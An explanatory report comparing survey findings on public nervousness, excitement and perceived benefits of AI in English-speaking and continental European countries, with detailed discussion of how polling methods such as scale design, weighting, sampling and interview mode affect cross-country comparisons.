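# Public attitudes to AI in English-speaking countries and continental Europe, and how far survey answers can be compared across countries

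## How surveys compare countries' attitudes to AI

Polling companies and research institutes have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), and the answers differ widely. In China, Indonesia and Thailand most people report excitement. Opinion is less favourable in Europe, North America and Australia, and pollsters repeatedly find that people in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland give more negative answers than people in continental Europe.

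The split may mean that English-speaking publics think worse of AI. But some of it could come from the polling, for example from how people in different countries use a rating scale, how the question was translated, or who agreed to take part. To judge, readers need to know how pollsters turn individual answers into a national figure.

Since December 2021, Ipsos, a market-research company based in Paris, has been asking people whether they agree with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." For the 2025 edition of its AI Monitor, the company surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 in 30 countries and reported that 61% agreed in Great Britain, 50% in France and 29% in Japan (Ipsos, 2025).

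### From one answer to a national percentage

A Likert item, named after the American psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement that people answer on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A common version offers "strongly agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree", "strongly disagree" and "don't know". Ipsos (2024) used it in 17 countries for the statement "I feel satisfied with my quality of life". A British respondent who feels slightly uneasy about AI might pick "somewhat agree" for a statement about AI.

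A four-step scale like this has no middle answer, so someone with mixed feelings must lean one way or say they have no answer. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and noted that 37% of people chose the middle answer when the Pew Research Center, a polling institute in Washington, offered one.

Next the pollster merges "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" into a single percentage agreeing, the figure that most polls publish and newspapers repeat. A slightly uneasy Briton then counts the same as one who is frightened of AI. On the quality-of-life statement, 33% agreed strongly and 45% somewhat in the United States, compared with 47% and 31% in India, but the merged figure for both countries is 78%. For the nervousness statement, Ipsos's country charts give only the merged figure, so a reader cannot tell how many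 of the 61% of Britons who agreed did so strongly.

Ipsos includes people who took neither side in the total, which lowers the percentage agreeing wherever many people are undecided. The charts in the previous year's AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2024) show this group's share for each country. For the nervousness statement, it was 9% on average, but 14% in Poland, 18% in India and 21% in Japan. In India, 51% agreed with the statement. Had Ipsos counted only those who took a side, the figure would have been 62% (51 divided by 82), and India would have moved from level with Belgium and Switzerland to level with Singapore without anyone changing their answer. But the gap between Britain and Poland would have stayed at about 27 points.

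Before publishing, the pollster also weights the answers, counting some people as more than one and others as less so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose under-35s make up 30% of a country's adults but only 20% of its sample. Each of them then counts as 1.5 people, and everyone older as 0.875. If half of the young and 70% of the rest agree with the statement, the raw result is 66% and the weighted one 64%. Pollsters usually weight by age, sex and region, and often by education too. Weighting corrects imbalances only in characteristics that the pollster has measured and whose distribution in the population is known.

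The surveys produce one number per country, and the usual next step is to rank the countries by it. The "30-country average" at the top of Ipsos's 2025 chart, 53%, matches the simple mean of the national figures, which gives Ireland as much weight as India. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reprints the Ipsos results as a heat map of the percentage agreeing. *The British reserve*, an Ipsos article on the 2026 edition, uses the heading "A nation of nerves" for the finding that 62% of Britons agreed with the nervousness statement, although nearly four in ten did not agree.

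### Who answers, and how

Most international polls about AI use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, usually for a small reward. The pollster selects panel members so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. This method is fast and cheap, and makes it possible to poll 30 countries in two weeks.

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for instance from a list of addresses, so that nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of selection. The pollster then tries to persuade the people drawn to take part, rather than letting people volunteer.

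Survey mode, meaning whether answers are collected online, by telephone or face to face, is separate from how respondents are chosen. An online survey doesn't have to rely on volunteers, though people often assume it does. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) explains that, for its American surveys, Pew recruits a standing panel at random and then questions the members online or by telephone. A face-to-face survey may not use a random sample, since an interviewer can fill a quota with whoever opens the door.

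Samples and interview methods can differ between countries within a single international poll. For the 2023 wave of its poll, reported in *AI is making the world more nervous*, Ipsos interviewed people online in 30 countries and mostly face to face in India. The minimum age was 18 in the United States, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand, 21 in Indonesia and Singapore, and 16 in 20 other countries. The maximum age was 74 everywhere except India.

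### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample will miss the true figure by a little, because a different draw would have picked different people. Statisticians express the likely size of the miss as a margin of error. For a percentage from a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who agree, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the results would lie within the margin of the true value.

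If 60% of a sample of 1,000 people agree (p = 0.6), then p × (1 − p) is 0.24. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0155, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The true share probably lies between 57% and 63%. With 500 people the margin grows to 4.3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a pollster has to interview four times as many people to halve it.

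Weighting makes survey estimates somewhat less precise because it can make them depend heavily on a few respondents. Ipsos' *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling* allows for this by multiplying the variance by 1.3. When opinion splits evenly, this gives a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5.0 points for a sample of 500.

The difference between two countries' results is subject to sampling error in both surveys. The two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin for the difference between a country with 1,000 respondents and one with 500 is √(3.5² + 5.0²), or about 6 points. For two samples of 1,000 it is about 5. Most differences between neighbouring countries in a ranking are therefore too small to be meaningful. In Ipsos's 2025 figures, Chile stood at 60%, Thailand, Singapore and Türkiye at 58% and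 Colombia at 56%, and a repeat of the survey could easily have changed their order. Sampling error would very rarely produce a gap as large as the 15 points between Britain's 61% and Germany's 46%, and it would hardly ever produce gaps in the same direction for most pairs of English-speaking and continental countries. It therefore does not explain the overall pattern, though the pattern could still be misleading for other reasons.

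The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, but volunteer panels are not randomly selected. Ipsos acknowledges in the same document that the chance of any given person ending up in an online sample is unknown, or zero for someone without internet access. Instead of a margin of error, it reports a credibility interval, which comes from a statistical model. The interval relies on the assumption that willingness to take online surveys is unrelated to the opinion under study once the pollster has adjusted for the characteristics it knows about. That is a strong assumption for questions about AI, because people who join internet panels may well be more at ease with technology than neighbours of the same age and schooling, and this difference may be larger in some countries than in others.

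The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters in the United States, discussed credibility intervals in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012). It warned the public not to rely on them as it would on margins of error, because an interval from a wrong model can look more precise than it is, and the model is hard to check. It also admitted that random samples have problems, chiefly that so many people now refuse to take part. Ipsos emphasized this in its reply, *Our Brave New World*, which argues that every kind of survey suffers from self-selection, refusals and gaps in coverage. Both are right, and in practice a printed "plus or minus 3.5" covers only one source of error, often a minor one.

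### The Anglosphere and continental Europe

The Anglosphere here means the United States, Great Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, though few polls include all six. Continental Europe means the European countries a given survey covers, apart from Britain and Ireland, so the list varies by poll. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, the ten countries are Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, not counting Türkiye.

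Ipsos reported in 2023 that nervousness about AI was highest in "all the predominantly English-speaking countries". By June 2024 its AI Monitor was using the term "Anglosphere" in text and charts, but mainly to group these countries with Europe as sceptics, in contrast to an enthusiastic Asia. In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Matt Carmichael, a senior vice-president at Ipsos, wrote that the Anglosphere, a group that no longer included New Zealand, showed "much more nervousness than excitement", while European countries were less nervous.

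Ipsos gave the results to the Guardian first, and the newspaper quoted Carmichael's remark. Its print story, *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025), brought the label "Anglosphere" from a pollster's slides to general readers. YouGov, which ran its own poll in August 2025, also used the word. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The label has therefore covered six, five and four countries, and the set of European countries compared with them has varied even more.

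### Why two countries can differ on the same item

Suppose every poll overstated nervousness by five points everywhere. Each national figure would be wrong, and every comparison between countries would still be right, since the error cancels when one figure is subtracted from another. The trouble starts when the error is unequal. *Comparative survey research*, a chapter of an online methods textbook, makes the distinction between random error and the systematic kind, and it is the systematic kind that spoils comparisons between groups. Roughly:

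published gap = real gap + (bias in country A − bias in country B) + sampling error

A larger sample reduces only sampling error, so a joint task force of AAPOR and its international counterpart, WAPOR, says that pollsters must design comparability into a multinational survey from the start. Comparability is hard to achieve in surveys about AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe AI as "a varied and shifting concept" and stress that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

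For an item such as the nervousness statement, a gap between two countries can come from any of these:

- People in one country really are more nervous about AI.
- People in one country more readily agree with statements in general, or more readily pick the ends of a scale, whatever the topic.
- The translated question, or the translated answers, are stronger or weaker than the original.
- The pollster reached a different slice of the population in each country, or reached it by a different method.
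- "Artificial intelligence" calls up a chatbot in one country and a factory robot or a surveillance camera in another.

Several of these factors can affect a single figure, sometimes in opposite directions. Two countries could both show 55% agreement with a statement of worry about AI, even though one public is warier, because people there are less inclined to agree with survey statements in general.

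## Polls of online panels, where the pattern is clearest

Ipsos, YouGov, Mandate and Public First have each polled people in several countries about AI, and in all four polls the United States is among the most negative Western countries. The polls agree less about Canada, Australia and France. Most of the detail comes from Ipsos, which covers the most countries and has repeated its questions every year since 2023.

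### Ipsos in 2026

For the 2026 edition of its AI Monitor, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, an average of about 735 per country. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the edition for New Zealand readers, gives the results for every country. It also includes New Zealand's 2025 figures, which are missing from that year's international report.

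Two other statements open with the same words as the one about nervousness and end "make me excited" or "have more benefits than drawbacks". The percentages agreeing in the six Anglosphere countries and in nine continental ones were:

| Country | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67 | 26 | 34 |
| Australia | 67 | 36 | 43 |
| New Zealand | 65 | 40 | 46 |
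| United States | 64 | 33 | 38 |
| Ireland | 63 | 43 | 47 |
| Great Britain | 62 | 29 | 38 |
| **Mean of these six** | **65** | **35** | **41** |
| Sweden | 57 | 36 | 47 |
| Spain | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| Hungary | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| France | 49 | 33 | 38 |
| Netherlands | 47 | 34 | 38 |
| Belgium | 46 | 36 | 41 |
| Italy | 45 | 47 | 53 |
| Germany | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Poland | 37 | 44 | 47 |
| **Mean of these nine** | **47** | **40** | **45** |

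Nervousness is 18 points higher on average in the English-speaking countries than in continental Europe. Excitement is only 5 points lower and belief in AI's benefits 4 points lower, so the two groups differ mainly on nervousness in these figures. In both the United States and France, 33% were excited and 38% saw more benefits than drawbacks, but 64% of Americans said AI made them nervous, compared with 49% of the French. Australia and Belgium also match on excitement, at 36%, but differ by 21 points on nervousness.

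Undecided people don't explain the gap in nervousness. In the six English-speaking countries, an average of 29% disagreed that AI made them nervous, compared with 45% in the nine continental ones. The share taking neither side was similar, at 7% and 8% respectively.

The two groups differed modestly or not at all on some of the survey's other statements. An average of 37% of people in the six English-speaking countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 44% in the nine continental ones. But France was the least trusting of the 32 countries, at 26%, just below Canada at 27%. Almost equal shares of the two groups said they had a good understanding of what AI is, at 69% in the English-speaking countries and 68% in the continental ones.

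The Ipsos press release *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. In Thailand, 61% said AI made them nervous and 77% said it made them excited. In India, 63% said nervous and 79% said excited. The English-speaking countries are unusual in combining high nervousness with low excitement. Excitement is just as low in France and the Netherlands, but people there are much less nervous.

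A gap this concentrated on one statement needs checking against questions worded differently.

### Differences within each group

The six English-speaking countries are within 5 points of one another on nervousness. The nine continental countries range from 37% in Poland to 57% in Sweden, a spread wider than the gap between the two group averages. Sweden is 5 points from both Britain and Spain, and further from every other continental country. Sampling error alone could produce a 5-point difference between two samples of 1,000.

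The gap between the groups can be judged against the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical country lies from its group's average. On nervousness, the standard deviation among the nine continental countries is about 6 points, and the gap is three times as large. On benefits, the standard deviation is about 7 points and the gap is only 4.

The smaller gaps depend on which European countries a pollster includes. Without Spain and Italy, the average share of people on the continent who see more benefits than drawbacks falls from 45% to 43%, and the lead over the English-speaking countries falls from 4 points to less than 2. The average for nervousness stays at 47%. A poll that covered only France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands would have put the share who see more benefits slightly below that in the six English-speaking countries.

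Ireland doesn't fully fit either description. Its people are as nervous about AI as those in the other English-speaking countries, but they are more excited about it than people in six of the nine continental countries, and their views on its benefits match those in Poland and Sweden.

### Four waves of the same statements

Ipsos asked people in all 15 countries whether they agreed with the three statements in every wave from 2023 to 2026. It interviewed 22,816 people in 31 countries in May and June 2023 and 23,685 in 32 countries in April and May 2024. New Zealand's 2025 figures are additional to the 30 countries in that year's international report. The average percentages agreeing are below, first for the six English-speaking countries and then for the nine continental ones (Sweden, Spain, Hungary, France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy, Germany and Poland). The averages exclude Switzerland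 because Ipsos didn't survey it in 2023 or 2026.

| Wave | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 and 48 | 39 and 43 | 41 and 44 |
| 2024 | 65 and 47 | 39 and 42 | 44 and 45 |
| 2025 | 64 and 49 | 39 and 42 | 45 and 47 |
| 2026 | 65 and 47 | 35 and 40 | 41 and 45 |

The nervousness gap has stayed between 15 and 18 points. In all four waves, nervousness was higher in each of the six English-speaking countries than in any of the nine continental ones, although the gap between the closest pair narrowed from 9 points in 2023 (Ireland and Sweden) to 5 in 2026 (Britain and Sweden). The gaps on excitement and benefits were small throughout, and the groups were almost level on benefits in 2024.

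Before this steady period, nervousness rose by an average of 12 points between Ipsos's waves of December 2021 and mid-2023, and it rose in every country that took part in both. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. National figures can therefore shift a great deal in 18 months, but in the three years since mid-2023 neither group's average has moved by more than 2 points from one wave to the next.

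Opinion about benefits has been less settled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used the Ipsos series to show growing optimism between 2022 and 2025, when the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. A year later the share had fallen from 49% to 37% in Germany and from 43% to 38% in Britain, which cancelled the whole rise in both countries. In France it fell by only 3 points, so most of the gain remained.

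Excitement about AI has changed differently across the English-speaking countries. In Britain it fell from 42% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, with 8 points of the fall in the last year. Over the same period it fell from 37% to 26% in Canada but rose from 38% to 43% in Ireland. In the last year it also fell by 8 points in Germany and 7 in France, so the latest decline is not limited to English-speaking countries.

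### YouGov's nine countries

In its August 2025 poll, YouGov asked people whether their overall view of AI was positive or negative, and whether AI would bring more benefits or more drawbacks. The poll is a useful check because it did not rely on people agreeing with a statement about nervousness. Its English-speaking group left out Ireland and New Zealand, and YouGov called the five continental countries Western European.

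YouGov reported that between 33% and 40% of people in each country described their overall view of AI as neither positive nor negative. Opinion was most favourable in Spain, where 37% had a positive view and 21% a negative one. In Britain and the United States, 25% had a positive view and 38–39% a negative one.

The two groups did not overlap on the question about benefits. In the English-speaking countries, 25–28% expected more benefits than drawbacks and 31–36% expected more drawbacks. In the Western European countries, only 14–27% expected more drawbacks. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) published the national figures in a YouGov research paper, along with results from follow-up surveys in September and December 2025. The follow-up surveys had no Danish sample but added the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. They also asked about AI's effect on society and on economic growth. For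 these questions, the table gives the percentage expecting or seeing a positive effect minus the percentage saying it is negative.

| Country | More benefits, % (August) | More drawbacks, % (August) | Society, net (late 2025) | Economy, net (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 36 | −23 | −6 |
| Australia | 25 | 33 | −10 | −2 |
| Great Britain | 28 | 31 | −23 | −10 |
| Canada | 28 | 31 | −2 | +7 |
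| France | 31 | 27 | −13 | −14 |
| Germany | 35 | 24 | −5 | +5 |
| Italy | 36 | 22 | +3 | +5 |
| Denmark | 42 | 14 | – | – |
| Spain | 49 | 18 | +20 | +18 |
| Netherlands | – | – | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | – | – | +1 | +10 |
| Romania | – | – | +17 | +12 |

Eight countries were in both this YouGov poll and the 2025 Ipsos survey. In Ipsos's survey, an average of 43% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 49% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, a gap of 6 points. YouGov's figures for the same countries average 27% and 38%, a gap of 11. The form of the question probably accounts for some of the difference between the polls. In these eight countries, 13–24% of Ipsos's respondents took neither side, compared with 33–42% of YouGov's. Australia's figure was 47% in Ipsos's survey and 25% in YouGov's, while Spain's was 53% and 49%.

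YouGov found a larger difference between the groups on benefits than Ipsos did, without using the word "nervous" or asking people to agree or disagree. This is good evidence that the Anglosphere pattern is not simply a product of one Ipsos statement. But the YouGov difference depends heavily on Spain and Denmark, and France was only 3 points above Britain and Canada.

#### Jobs and careers

In all nine countries, the most common expectation was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Between 45% and 66% of respondents said so, with Britain and Australia joint highest. No more than 14% in any country thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

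People were much less worried about their own work. Among those with a job, 67–80% were not worried about AI's effect on it, and YouGov found the English-speaking countries spread throughout the ranking on this question. The two groups of countries differed again when YouGov asked about future careers, which worried 33–36% in the four English-speaking countries and 21–28% in the five others. The gap was wider among people aged 18 to 29, with 40–49% worried in the English-speaking countries and 23–38% in the others.

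In Ipsos's 2026 results, people in Britain and New Zealand were also more pessimistic about the national job market than about their own jobs. In Britain, 56% expected AI to make the job market worse, but only 22% of workers thought it would replace their own job within five years, well below the 32-country average of 35%. In New Zealand, the figures were 58% and 23%.

#### Seventeen areas of life

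YouGov also asked whether AI had so far had a positive or negative effect in 17 areas. Net figures for healthcare and medicine were positive in all nine countries, between +21 and +50, and people also gave AI good ratings for its effect on everyday tasks at home and at work. Net figures were negative in every country for national democracy, news and the media, older people, dating, and peace and security.

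The countries disagreed most about job security, which scored −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Scores for creative culture ranged from −25 in Britain to +30 in Spain, with Italy at +17. Germans were far more positive than people in the other countries about transport (+43, against +8 to +26) and fighting crime (+39, against +2 to +14).

YouGov concluded that the English-speaking countries were more negative across all 17 areas. That is true as a general tendency, but not of every country. English and colleagues report that 51% of Germans considered AI's effect on news and the media negative, the same share as in Australia, and that Canada's 44% was almost the same as Denmark's 43%. On the running of local and national government, Britain and France both scored −20, and Australia, at −15, was less negative than France.

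#### The follow-up surveys

By late 2025 the difference between English-speaking and continental European countries had become less clear in YouGov's data. Canadians and Germans were evenly split between positive and negative views of AI in general, and Australians and the French were slightly more negative than positive. Britain and the United States were still clearly the most sceptical. The French were the most negative about AI's effect on the economy, and Canadians were more optimistic about it than Germans or Italians.

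The three countries that were not in YouGov's August survey make the continental group look more positive, since none of them had a net negative score on society or the economy. Even without them, Canada would still have ranked among the continental countries on both questions. The late-2025 surveys therefore support a contrast between Britain and the United States on one side and Spain and Romania on the other, with most of the rest in between.

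Countries ranked differently on support for regulation. English and colleagues asked whether governments should regulate AI effectively even if this slowed its development, or let it develop freely. In Britain 78% chose regulation, as did 76% in Australia and 71% in the United States, but so did 73% in Spain, where feelings about AI were among the warmest. The lowest figures were 55% in Romania and 59% in Germany.

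English and colleagues also suggest that opinion in English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the European Union, because social changes have often reached Europe several years later. If so, continental nervousness should be catching up. In Ipsos's series, the average for the nine continental countries was 48% in 2023 and 47% in 2026. Three years may be too short to see such a lag, but the figures don't support the idea so far.

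### Mandate and Public First

Mandate, a polling company, asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental countries about AI. Social Europe, an online politics magazine, reported the results in 2026. 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people across the continental countries.

This question is about effects that have already happened, so it measures something different from Ipsos's statement about nervousness. The result fits YouGov's, in which Britain and the United States had the lowest net scores on society. There are presumably some large differences between countries within the continental European average, as there are in the Ipsos and YouGov figures, but Social Europe's article gives national figures for this question only for the United States and Britain.

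The divide was wider among progressive voters. As many as 57% of them in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Mandate also found that 63% of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news. The continental figures were between a third and a half as high.

Social Europe attributes the gap to the many continental Europeans who have yet to make up their minds. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know what they thought of AI's merits. The comparison is incomplete without the matching figures for the United States and Britain, and YouGov's data count against this explanation. An average of 41% of people in YouGov's four English-speaking countries did not choose between benefits and drawbacks, compared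 with 40% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

The polls also disagree about how much people use AI. Mandate found that 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot every week, against 65% of Spaniards, and Social Europe concluded that English speakers used AI least. In the YouGov follow-up, 37% of Americans used AI at least weekly for personal purposes, less than in Spain (41%) or the Netherlands (43%) but more than in Italy (35%) or France (about a quarter). Low use may be more specific to Britain than to English-speaking countries in general.

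Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, published in June 2026, reports that just over a third put the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years. The United States and Canada had the most negative net scores on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany in that order. Nigeria was the most positive.

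The 15 countries include only three from the Anglosphere and three from continental Europe, including Poland. Public First found France more negative than Britain, so its ranking is closer to that in YouGov's late-2025 surveys than to Ipsos's chart of nervousness. But Canada ranked near the bottom in Public First's poll and in the middle in YouGov's, perhaps because Public First asked about the future and YouGov asked about effects so far.

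### What online panels can and cannot show

The main strength of these polls is that they are repeated, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out when years are compared. The fall in British excitement about AI from 42% to 29% is therefore better established than either figure alone. These comparisons become unreliable if the panel changes, for example because the company has started using respondents from a new supplier, and published reports rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to notice.

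Agreement between Ipsos and YouGov also strengthens the evidence, because the companies use different panels and a peculiarity in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. But both rely on volunteers, so their agreement cannot rule out an error that all such samples share.

Recruitment can also differ between countries within one poll. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) describes recruitment for a 21-country survey commissioned by Google. In 20 countries, Ipsos used its own panels, partners' panels and river sampling, which invites people through links and advertisements as they browse the internet. In the United States, it used KnowledgePanel, an online panel whose members it recruits at random from postal addresses. Differences between American and German answers in that survey could therefore come partly from comparing a random sample with a volunteer one.

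Unrepresentative panels can create false differences between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70% of people are at ease with technology and 30% are not, and that 40% of the first group and 80% of the second are nervous about AI. The true figure in both countries is then 52%. If one country's panel matches its population but 85% of the other's panel is at ease with technology, the polls will show 52% and 46%, a 6-point gap that does not exist. Weighting by age, sex and region would remove only part of it.

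An error of that size could explain the whole gap between the two groups on excitement or on benefits in the Ipsos figures, but it could hardly explain the 18-point gap in nervousness. On the same assumptions, the share of people at ease with technology would have to differ by 45 points between the panels, and in the same direction every year across six English-speaking and nine continental countries. Such a difference should also have produced a large gap in excitement, which Ipsos did not find.

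The panels also leave out people who never go online, who in Western countries are few and mostly old. Ipsos's upper age limit excludes most of the oldest people, who use AI least. The effect on nervousness is hard to predict, because across the 32 countries in 2026, adults under 35 were both the most nervous group (52%) and the most excited (56%).

The panels' weakness is clearest in their results for Italy. Italy has been one of the less nervous European countries in every Ipsos wave since 2024. In YouGov's poll, 36% of Italians expected more benefits than drawbacks and 22% expected the reverse. But when Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed a random sample of Italians by telephone, Italy was the only country to match the United States in concern about AI, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported.

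## Surveys of random samples, where the pattern is weaker

The Italian result comes from a survey that Pew ran in 25 countries in 2025, using random samples. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April, about 1,180 per country. In June, it asked 5,023 Americans the same question about their feelings towards AI. Four of the countries are in the Anglosphere: the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom (hereafter Britain). Nine are in continental Europe: France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The survey did not include Ireland or New Zealand.

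### Concern against excitement

Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The question has no statement to agree with, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content) cannot push the result towards concern.

Pew's question also makes people weigh one feeling against the other. Someone who finds AI both worrying and exciting would agree with two of Ipsos's statements and be counted as nervous. The same person would probably answer "equally" to Pew and not be counted in the figure that newspapers quote.

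Pew Research Center published the first three columns below. The last column is calculated from them and shows what share of the people who chose one side or the other were concerned.

| Country | More concerned, % | Equally, % | More excited, % | Concerned among those taking a side, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 83 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 79 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 83 |
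| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 75 |
| **Mean of these four** | **46** | **42** | **11** | **80** |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 81 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 82 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 67 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 71 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 65 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 58 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 63 |
| **Mean of these nine** | **37** | **44** | **16** | **70** |

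The English-speaking average is still 8.5 points higher, but this difference is about half the gap in Ipsos's nervousness figures. It is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation among the nine continental countries, about 7 points. In Ipsos's 2026 data, the gap was three times the standard deviation.

Italy and Greece fit the pattern worst and account for most of its weakness. Without them, the continental average falls to 34% and the gap grows to 12 points. Greece was not among the continental countries in the online Ipsos and YouGov comparisons.

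Canada, at 45%, comes just below Greece and 6 points above Spain. Britain ties with Spain at 39%, so this column alone does not distinguish it from the continental countries. But among people who took a side, three-quarters of Britons were concerned, a higher share than in any continental country except Italy and Greece. Whether Britain fits the pattern depends on whether one counts the 46% who said "equally".

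Pew and Ipsos also differ on which continental publics are the most worried. Sweden was the most nervous of the nine continental countries in Ipsos's 2026 survey, but in Pew's it had the second-lowest concern and the most excitement. Italy was among the less nervous countries in Ipsos's survey but had the highest concern in Pew's. Across the eight continental countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two sets of figures is −0.15, where 1 would mean the countries lined up perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship. The surveys are a year apart and eight countries are few, but if national levels of worry were stable, the figures ought to match better. Worry is high in Australia, Canada and the United States in both surveys, so the results are more consistent for the Anglosphere than for the continent.

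Distrust of government does not separate the groups as concern does. An average of 58% in the four English-speaking countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 51% in the nine continental ones. Australia and Greece have almost the same level of concern, but 65% of Australians trusted their country on regulation and only 22% of Greeks did. The groups also reported being about equally informed, with an average of 43% in the English-speaking countries and 42% in the continental ones saying they had heard or read a lot about AI.

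### A wider gap among the young

Pew also broke down concern by age, and the averages for the same thirteen countries show where the English-speaking publics stand out.

| Age | Four English-speaking countries, % more concerned | Nine continental countries, % more concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| 35–49 | 41 | 33 | 8 |
| 50 and over | 52 | 44 | 8 |

Among people under 35, concern stood at 47% in the United States, 42% in Australia, 36% in Canada and 31% in Britain. Italy, at 34%, was the only continental country above Britain. The other continental countries ranged from 18% in Greece to 26% in the Netherlands.

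Greek and Italian worry belongs mainly to older people. In Greece, 59% of those aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, 41 points more than among the young. In the United States the difference between the oldest and youngest groups was 7 points. (Older people were also less likely to answer at all in several countries, including Canada, Greece and Italy, which makes their figures a little less certain.)

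This may explain part of the disagreement with the online panels. In Greece, 52% of people who went online several times a day or less were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. If the same holds in Italy, a panel of keen internet users with an upper age limit of 74 would miss many worried people. The gap between the English-speaking and continental groups would then look larger online than in the whole population. Heavy internet users in the United States could also be less worried than other Americans, but an unbalanced panel would probably distort the American figure less because the age difference there is so small.

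### Answering a person and answering a screen

Pew Research Center's survey method varied by country. It interviewed people by telephone in Canada, Britain and all nine continental countries. In the United States, members of its standing panel, who were recruited at random, answered online or by telephone. Australian respondents came from an online panel that was also recruited at random and offered more than one way of answering.

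The two English-speaking countries with the most concern are therefore the two where Pew did not rely on the telephone. Among the countries surveyed by telephone, concern averages 42% in Canada and Britain and 37% in the nine continental countries, a gap of 5 points. An average of only two countries is weak evidence, and leaving out the United States could explain the 5-point figure as easily as holding the survey method constant.

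Survey mode can change answers, partly because people tend to give more polite or respectable answers when an interviewer is listening and are freer to be harsh on a screen. In a 2014 experiment, Pew randomly assigned members of its American panel to answer the same questions by telephone or on the web. People on the web gave politicians more strongly negative ratings, while people on the telephone described their own family and social lives more favourably. Random assignment matters because people who choose to answer online differ in age and schooling from people who prefer the telephone.

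It is less clear that this effect applies to attitudes to AI. Few people would be embarrassed to tell a stranger that AI worries them, and an interviewer is unlikely to take offence, so the effect may well be smaller than it is for ratings of named politicians.

The order of the answers could matter too. In the American questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) randomly varied the order of the two one-sided answers between respondents but always put "equally concerned and excited" last. People tend to favour the first answers when they read a list and the last when they hear one. If Pew's telephone interviewers also read this middle answer last, some people would have chosen it because of its position.

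The English-speaking figures fit this account. In the United States and Australia 38% said "equally", compared with 45% in Canada and 46% in Britain. But in Italy, Spain and Greece, which were surveyed by telephone, the share was 37–39%, so national differences matter at least as much as any effect of the telephone. The last column of the Pew table is useful here because it leaves out the middle answer. On that measure Canada and Britain average 79% and the continental countries 70%, nearly the same gap as with all four English-speaking countries.

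The difference in survey mode could have made Pew's gap somewhat too large, but it probably did not create it. As a rough calculation, suppose that answering on a screen adds 5 points to the share of people who say they are more concerned. Taking 5 points off the American and Australian figures lowers the English-speaking average from 46% to 43% and the gap from 8.5 points to 6. Closing the gap would take an effect of 17 points in both countries. Mode cannot explain the Ipsos gap, since Ipsos questions people online in all the countries compared.

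### Pew's 37 countries in 2026

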